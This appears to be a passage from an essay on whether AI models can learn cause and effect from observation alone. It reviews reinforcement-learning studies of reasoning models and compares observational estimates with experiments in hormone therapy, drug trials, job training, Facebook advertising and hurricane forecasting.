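In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by applying this method directly to a pretrained model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. During training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its own work.

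DeepSeek-R1-Zero may be weaker evidence for learning by trial and error than it appears, because practice could have brought out abilities that the model had already acquired from text. The pretrained model already solved about one problem in six, and its training text contained a great deal of mathematics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also cites research that found backtracking and self-checking in models that had only been pretrained.

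### Does practice add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it solves it at least once with probability

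1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right only 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the pretrained models they started from, called base models. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues checked the base models' successes on the hardest problems by hand and found that most came from valid reasoning, not lucky guesses.

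Training can raise a model's average score on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 95% but lowers the other to zero. The average score on the first attempt rises from 5% to 47.5%. But in 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only one.

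Later studies with small models found much the same. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the model's answers to 29 school maths problems went from wrong to right after training, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early gain came from learning the required answer format, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong. By that standard, most gains came from finishing within the length limit and answering more reliably.

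Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that practice can lead a model to solutions that were effectively out of reach before. In their puzzle, a model reduces a string of letters to a single letter by applying rules such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", and every step can be checked. On harder puzzles, applying one rule at a time makes the answer longer than the model's limit. Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 new puzzles, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of the puzzles and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard puzzles within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", which is valid but never appeared in its pretraining data.

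Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful answers. This copy improved faster at first but then stopped improving, because a successful answer can include an invalid step, which the copy learns to repeat. GRPO compares successful answers with failed ones, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures. The researchers found the same advantage for reinforcement learning with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

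The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making simple skills more reliable, so that the model can combine them. If a model gets each step of a 30-step problem right 70% of the time, its chance of getting all 30 right is about one in 44,000, so it would probably fail even with 1,024 attempts. If practice raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds on about one attempt in five, without having learned any new kind of step.

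However, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because every reward then equals the average and all the advantages are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe this limitation in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They therefore chose 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, showed it a stronger model's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, across five models and three tests, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. In both studies, learning from a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems that the model could solve.

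### How much each stage contributes

The share of computing power used for reinforcement learning varies widely. In the project that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes, it took about 1.4 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 17% of the total, not counting some data generation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that training after pretraining took more computing power than pretraining did.

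*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The leading companies turned to reinforcement learning around April 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast from that month as before.

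In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov made a broader estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability grew 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the recent progress thus came from something other than better prediction. That progress came partly from trial and error, but developers also train models on other models' solutions and give them more time to think. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

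Progress in pretraining has also sped up again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* had described a shift to reinforcement learning after progress in scaling up pretraining slowed. Since February 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year, compared with 0.022 a year before, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). These figures are for text consisting of OpenAI's own code, so they may not reflect progress on other kinds of text equally well.

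Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that models pretrained for longer also improved faster during reinforcement learning. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then on synthetic reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. With a small training budget, it was best to use nearly all of it on pretraining, but the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning led the model to play correct moves it had almost never played before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

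The combination has gone furthest beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI's major results began with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76. This suggests that strong pretraining matters, but it doesn't show how much pretraining contributed compared with the practice that followed. AlphaProof shows more clearly what practice adds, because most of its training proofs came from its own attempts. A proof checker can confirm a result that nobody has written down, so a learner that starts from human text can go beyond what the text contains.

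Success in mathematics is weaker evidence that a model can learn how the physical world works. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a mathematician never has to ask whether a hidden timer caused the result. Forethought considers generalisation from reinforcement learning still fairly limited, so skill at proofs may not carry over to problems that no program can check.

### What text has and video lacks

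Several features that helped language models succeed are weaker or missing in video, though people often cite that success as an argument for learning from video.

| Feature of text | Video |
|---|---|
| People chose what to record | Partly true of uploaded video, but not of a fixed camera |
| It often names actions and gives reasons for them | Actions are visible, but reasons usually appear only in speech |
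| Predicting it is already a way of acting | Predicting frames doesn't move a robot |
| A program can check many tasks cheaply | Possible in simulation, but difficult with real objects |

The third feature is that a model that predicts the next word can also write, so it already has a policy. DeepSeek could therefore start reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model that solved some of the problems. A video model has no policy to start from. V-JEPA 2 needed recordings of robot actions before it could control an arm, and a robot that fails at every attempt is in the same position as Cai's models on problems they never solved. OpenAI's Minecraft program avoided this problem by learning from inferred keypresses, which gave it a policy good enough to improve by practice.

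Video has one advantage over the text of a scientific paper because it can show the steps as well as the finished product. A carpentry tutorial can show a failed cut and the adjustment to the saw. Many tutorials also include a spoken explanation, but V-JEPA 2 learned from the pictures alone. Lampinen's results suggest that leaving out the speech is a mistake, since a sentence can identify the cause when several possible causes always appear together in the pictures.

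## Observation and experiment in medicine, economics, astronomy and weather forecasting

Researchers in medicine and economics had a version of this dispute long before AI researchers did. For some questions, they have estimated the same effect twice, once from records of what people chose to do and once from an experiment, so the two estimates can be compared. Weather forecasting and astronomy show how much researchers can learn when they can hardly experiment.

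### Hormones and heart disease

Since 1976, researchers on the Nurses' Health Study have sent a large group of American nurses a questionnaire every two years. In *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease* (1996), Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues compared nurses who took hormones after menopause with nurses who didn't, over up to 16 years. After adjustment for other known risk factors, the risk of major heart disease was 0.39 times as high in women who took estrogen with progestin as in women who took no hormones.

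The Women's Health Initiative then tested the same combination by experiment, randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either the hormones or a placebo. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports that the hormone group had 1.24 times the rate of heart disease, with 39 cases per 10,000 women per year compared with 33 in the placebo group. In the first year, the hormone group's rate was 1.81 times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the overall ratio, 1.00 to 1.54, is only weak evidence of harm, but it rules out anything like 0.39. The board that monitored the trial recommended stopping it early because the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

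The hormones also lowered LDL cholesterol, which is associated with heart disease, and raised HDL cholesterol, which is associated with healthy hearts. Someone who knew only those associations would have predicted fewer heart attacks.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, found that confounding probably didn't cause most of the disagreement, although women who choose hormones may be richer or more careful about their health. They went back to the nurses' records and treated them as a series of trials. In each one, they divided the eligible women into those who were just starting hormones and those who weren't, then counted cases of heart disease from that moment, whether or not the women later started or stopped taking them.

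| Relative risk of heart disease with estrogen and progestin | Early period | Whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses, original analysis | – | 0.39 |
| Nurses, analysed as trials | 1.42 (two years) | 0.96 |
| Randomised trial | 1.81 (one year) | 1.24 |

An invented, extreme case shows why it matters when a study starts counting. Suppose that 10 women in every 1,000 are going to have a heart attack in the next ten years, one each year, and that hormones bring all ten attacks forward to the first year and do nothing else. If a researcher counts from the first pill, the hormone group has ten times as many heart attacks in the first year and the same number over ten years. But if the researcher enrols women who have already taken hormones for a year, the hormone group has no heart attacks after enrolment and the other group has nine. Hormones then seem to prevent heart attacks completely, even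 though the two groups were equally healthy and equally rich to begin with.

Hernán and colleagues think that length of follow-up and time since menopause explain most of the difference between the two studies' results. In their reanalysis, the relative risk was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others, though chance could account for either figure. The women in the trial were 63 on average, so many were long past menopause.

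The trial's result was therefore right for the women in it but not for everyone. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed its strongest warning from hormone products. *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) reports a long-term study in which the treatment did not raise the risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death in women aged 45 to 59.

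### Copying trials with insurance records

Hernán and colleagues already knew what the trial had found, which makes it easier to arrive at the same answer. In 2023, Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, reported a larger and stricter test called RCT-DUPLICATE. They tried to reproduce 32 drug trials with the records of American health insurers:

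1. They translated the trial's rules about patients, drugs and outcomes into things that an insurance record contains.
2. They included only patients who were just starting one of the two drugs.
3. From more than 100 characteristics, they estimated each patient's probability of getting one drug rather than the other, known as a propensity score. They then matched patients who had nearly the same score but got different drugs.
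4. They registered the plan publicly before looking at how the patients on each drug had fared.

The correlation between the trials' results and the database results was 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The database estimate fell within the trial's margin of error in 66% of cases. Among the 16 trials whose design the records could copy closely, the correlation was 0.93 and 88% of the estimates fell within the margin of error. Among the other 16, the correlation was 0.53 and 50% of the estimates did.

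These are best-case results. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that seemed possible to copy using insurance records, and divided them into closer and looser copies only after the fact. The overall correlation also depends heavily on a few trials. Leaving out one or two of them can lower it to 0.44 or raise it to 0.86.

The individual trials are more informative than the correlation. In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer bad outcomes with the drug being tested.

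| Trial | Condition | Trial result | Database, before matching | Database, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| RECORD1 | Blood clots after surgery | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| IMPACT | Lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Matching removed most of the error in LEADER and HORIZON-PFT, but less than half in SAVOR-TIMI. SAVOR-TIMI compared an expensive new drug with a placebo. Insurers don't pay for placebos, so the researchers using insurance records had to compare the new drug with a cheap old one. Patients who get expensive drugs tend to be wealthier, and insurance records contain little information about wealth. In RECORD1, matching moved the estimate further from the trial's.

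IMPACT is different because the trial and the database analysis probably addressed different questions. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual medicine on the day they joined, which can cause a flare-up, so part of the new drug's advantage may have come from taking away a treatment that worked. Few doctors would do that, so the trial may be a poorer guide to ordinary practice than the database analysis. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* traces much of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE to stopping treatment in this way, to treatment that began in hospital, where insurers don't record the drugs, and to effects that took a long time to appear.

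Trial results can also differ from one another. EINSTEIN-DVT and EINSTEIN-PE tested the same blood thinner, the first in patients with clots in the leg and the second in patients with clots in the lung. Their estimates were 0.68 and 1.12, with wide margins of error. A single estimate from a database study could not match both.

Other researchers' observational copies of trials have done less well than RCT-DUPLICATE. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 comparisons and found a correlation of 0.58 between the copies' results and the trials', or 0.83 for the 62 closest copies. The copies were almost unbiased on average, with estimates 0.97 times the trials'. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 earlier reviews, has a similar average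 but "extreme" differences in 43% of comparisons, so an observational study can be wrong about a particular drug even when such studies are right on average.

The fairest test is to predict a trial's result before it is known. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) lists predictions for seven trials, six of which had reported results by April. In four of the six, the prediction and the result differed by no more than chance would explain. The best prediction was for SOUL, a diabetes trial. The raw records gave 0.54, matching gave 0.85, and the trial found 0.86. In one of the two failures, the database showed no difference between the treatments (1.01), but the trial found a clear one (0.79).

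The same researchers propose a way to combine a large amount of observation with a small amount of experiment. Suppose that a drug company has run a trial for one use of a drug and wants to know whether the drug also works for another. The researchers first copy the existing trial with insurance records and measure how far off the copy is. Then they study the new use with the same records and methods, and correct the result by the same error:

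database result = true effect + ξ

Here ξ is the net error on a logarithmic scale, so correcting for it means multiplying the ratio. RECORD1 tested a blood thinner after hip replacement, and the ratio was 0.17 in the database and 0.25 in the trial. If the database ratio for the same drug after knee replacement were 0.30, the corrected estimate would be 0.30 × 0.25 / 0.17, or about 0.44. The full method also allows for the precision of each study.

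This method resembles LeCun's proposal, in which a few recorded actions turn a model trained on video into one that can control something. The method assumes that ξ is about the same in both cases, which the researchers call untestable. The assumption is more plausible for hip and knee patients than for patients who take the drug for quite different reasons. The researchers offer the method as a check on a conclusion, not a substitute for the second trial.

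### Job training

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work demonstration, an American programme, provided up to a year of supervised work to people who had great trouble finding jobs, such as former prisoners and people recovering from drug addiction. Because the organisers chose participants at random from those eligible, the effect on earnings is easy to calculate. For the men the economist Robert LaLonde studied, it was $886 a year.

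LaLonde asked in 1986 whether economists could have found this without the experiment. As Imbens and Xu (2024) describe in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, he kept the people who had received training, replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, and applied the standard statistical methods of the time. The people in the surveys were very different from the trainees. In 1975, before the programme, the trainees had earned about $3,000, while the men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 in one and $19,000 in the other.

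Many of the estimates were large and negative, as if the training had made people poorer, and they varied widely between methods. Tests of how well each method fitted the data were little help in choosing the right one. Similarly, among the transformers trained on planetary orbits, the one with the best predictions had not learned the gravitational force.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used propensity scores to keep only the survey members who resembled the trainees. They also limited the sample to men with recorded 1974 earnings. Their estimates came close to the experimental benchmark of $1,794 for that sample, and many economists took this as encouraging evidence for observational methods.

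Imbens and Xu are more cautious. They applied ten modern methods to the same data and found that the methods largely agree once the two groups are similar enough to compare, but this doesn't make the methods right. With the other survey, the experimental benchmark for the comparable men was $306 and every method gave a negative estimate, though all of these figures were imprecise.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test by estimating the training's effect on earnings in 1975, which had to be zero because the training hadn't begun. The experiment gave an estimate of about zero, but every method that used survey members gave a large loss, even on the data where Dehejia and Wahba had succeeded. The trainees evidently differed from the survey members in some way that the other records didn't capture, so the match with the benchmark may have been partly luck.

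The methods did much worse on individuals than on averages. Imbens and Xu used a program to estimate how much each kind of trainee gained, given his age, schooling and past earnings. With the experimental controls, the estimates ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. With survey members as controls, they ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, although the average was about right. Discarding poorly matched people brought the two sets of estimates much closer together.

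Observation works better when something close to chance decides who gets what, because the conditions then resemble an experiment. Imbens and Xu give the example of a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which economists used to study how the size of a prize affected earnings. The data easily passed the placebo test, which used the players' earnings in the years before they won.

### Advertising on Facebook

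A large amount of data doesn't always make up for the lack of an experiment. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this on 663 advertising experiments at Facebook, with about 7.9 billion observations and more than 5,000 facts about each user. In each experiment, Facebook had withheld an ad from a random group of users. The researchers ignored this group and tried to recover the ad's effect by comparing users who had seen the ad with users who had been eligible to see it but hadn't.

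They used two methods. One matched users by propensity score, as in RCT-DUPLICATE. The other, double machine learning, trains one network to predict who will see the ad and another to predict who will buy, then looks for a connection between seeing and buying that the predictions don't explain. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ad increased each kind of response.

| Response | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
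|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as putting an item in the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method overstated the median effect on purchases almost fivefold. Facebook shows an ad to the people it expects to respond, so those who see it would have bought more than others even without it. Facebook chooses them through an auction for each opportunity to show an ad, and it doesn't keep most of the information that decides the auction. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the error is more of "a data problem" than a problem with the models, and that an outside company would do no better.

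One researcher, Tunuguntla, did recover an experiment's result from observational data by building a bidding system and recording every bid. This met *WhatIf*'s condition for a robot's log, that it record whatever influenced the choice of action. A modest number of records with that information is more useful than billions without it.

### Forecasting storms

Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because nobody chooses the weather. They only need to predict what will follow the present state of the atmosphere. This is a question of association, the lowest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, and a model can learn to answer it from past data. AI weather models mostly train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of decades of weather in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between measurements. They learn passively, although their training data partly comes from that physics-based model.

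AI models have done very well at forecasting hurricanes. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricanes as accurately three days ahead as earlier models did two days ahead. In September, hurricane specialist Michael Lowry wrote in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that it had also beaten that season's official forecasts of storm paths, by as much as 30% at five days. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three leading AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The versions in operational use improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide.

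Most storms resemble earlier storms. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues published an experiment in *PNAS* that tested whether an AI weather model could forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They trained copies of the model, FourCastNet, without any tropical cyclones of category 3 or above on the five-point scale of wind speed, then asked for forecasts of category 5 storms. The model did about as well on ordinary weather as a copy trained on everything, but it could not forecast the strongest storms accurately because it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. An average score over all weather would have hidden this failure.

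When researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model could still forecast them there with some skill because it had learned from strong storms in other basins. Dreamer 4 similarly applied the controls it had learned in one Minecraft world to two others. A passive learner may therefore not need to see a situation in every place where it could occur, but it seems to need an example from at least one of them.

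An older AI model, Pangu-Weather, had a related weakness. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few cyclones that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A physics-based model can handle a storm stronger than any on record because its equations still apply. Newton's formula has the same advantage over a network trained only on certain orbits.

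Meteorologists can run experiments on simulated hurricanes that they can't run on real ones. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic. A program searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would make the simulated storm turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm followed a path like Sandy's, with an even lower central pressure. Hakim and Agrawal did the same with four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data. The storms would supply rare cases that the records lack, but they would be only as accurate as the simulation is for storms that nobody has observed. Javed makes the same complaint about simulators.

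### Sciences that can hardly experiment

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether sciences that rely on observation are inferior to experimental ones. Ian Hacking thought that scientists have the best reason to believe in things they can use. Physicists can spray electrons at a target to change its charge, so he considered electrons real. Nobody can use a distant galaxy in this way, and in 1989 Hacking argued that astronomers' claims about objects such as gravitational lenses, whose gravity bends light from whatever is behind them, therefore deserve less confidence.

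Carol Cleland disagreed, using examples from geology and other sciences of the past. She argued that an event usually leaves many more traces than a researcher needs to identify it. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, lava and buried trees over a wide area, and a geologist can infer the eruption from a few of them. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because one overlooked condition can prevent it. Laboratory scientists have to make predictions of this kind, so they vary the conditions one by one, while geologists can look for a trace that decides between competing explanations. The best-known example of such a trace is the layer of iridium, a metal rare on Earth but common in asteroids, that dates from the time the dinosaurs died out.

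OpenAI's inverse dynamics model for Minecraft benefited from the same asymmetry. But a planner needs to work out what would have happened otherwise, which is a different task from working out what did happen. Geologists and astronomers also use the results of experiments. Astronomers, for example, know which elements a star contains because chemists have heated those elements on Earth and recorded the light they give off.

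Boyd and Matthiessen (2023), in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, reject the general claim that experiments are better than observations. They argue that the benefits people credit to experiment come from other features of a study, which some observations have and some experiments lack.

*Intervention and Experiment* argues that an experiment depends on control, not intervention. A researcher can get control through "deliberate positioning", which means choosing where and when to observe. Astronomers did this during the 1919 eclipse to test Einstein's theory of gravity. They did not alter the Sun or the stars, but they travelled to Brazil and to an island off West Africa, where they could photograph stars near the darkened Sun and measure how far their light had bent.

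If this is right, intervention has practical advantages but does not provide a better kind of evidence. I think the argument succeeds for astronomy, but the practical advantages matter a great deal elsewhere. The woman with the notebook could in principle do without her key if somebody else switched the lamps at random, but there may be nobody to do it. A robot can usually find out whether a cup will tip most quickly by pushing it.

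The argument does suggest a different division, which separates astronomers and infants, who have some control over what they observe, from V-JEPA 2, which had none.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Confounding works the same way for drugs, advertisements and robots, but robots' records can be much better. A doctor prescribes partly on impressions that never reach the insurance company. A program chooses its action from the inputs it receives, and an engineer can store all of them. The log of a robot that controlled itself can therefore include everything that influenced its choices, which Facebook's records did not. When a person steered the robot, the log may omit some of what that person noticed, just as insurance records omit the doctor's impressions.

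Drug effects are also smaller than many physical effects. Most of the drugs in RCT-DUPLICATE changed the risk by 10% to 40%, so a small bias can hide the effect or make it appear reversed. A cup pushed off a table falls every time, and no plausible confounder would lead a model that has watched a thousand such pushes to conclude that pushing prevents the fall. Medicine's problems with observation therefore overstate the danger of relying on it to learn large, immediate physical effects. They are a better guide to small or delayed effects, such as how a slightly different grip changes the chance of dropping a glass.

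Most robots can run experiments more easily than doctors can. The hormone trial enrolled 16,608 women and took more than five years, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign people to smoke. A robot can push a cup again in a few seconds. Observational methods are valuable in medicine partly because experiments are so slow and sometimes forbidden. That reason is weaker for machines, except in dangerous tasks such as driving.

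The biggest difference is how much must be estimated. The hormone trial, LaLonde's study and the advertising experiments each estimated one average effect at a time, whereas a world model must predict the result of any action in any situation. V-JEPA 2-AC describes an action with seven numbers. If each number could take only three values, there would be 3⁷, or 2,187, actions from a single position. Testing each action 20 times would take 43,740 attempts for one cup in one place.

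Nobody can run a separate experiment for each of these effects, so a robot has to apply what it learned from some actions to others. Imbens and Xu's results suggest that observational estimates are weakest here, because a method that got the average right was off by thousands of dollars for particular people. The drug researchers face the same difficulty, since their correction assumes that the error they measured in one case will be the same in the next. They can't check this without another trial, whereas a robot can often check it by trying the action.
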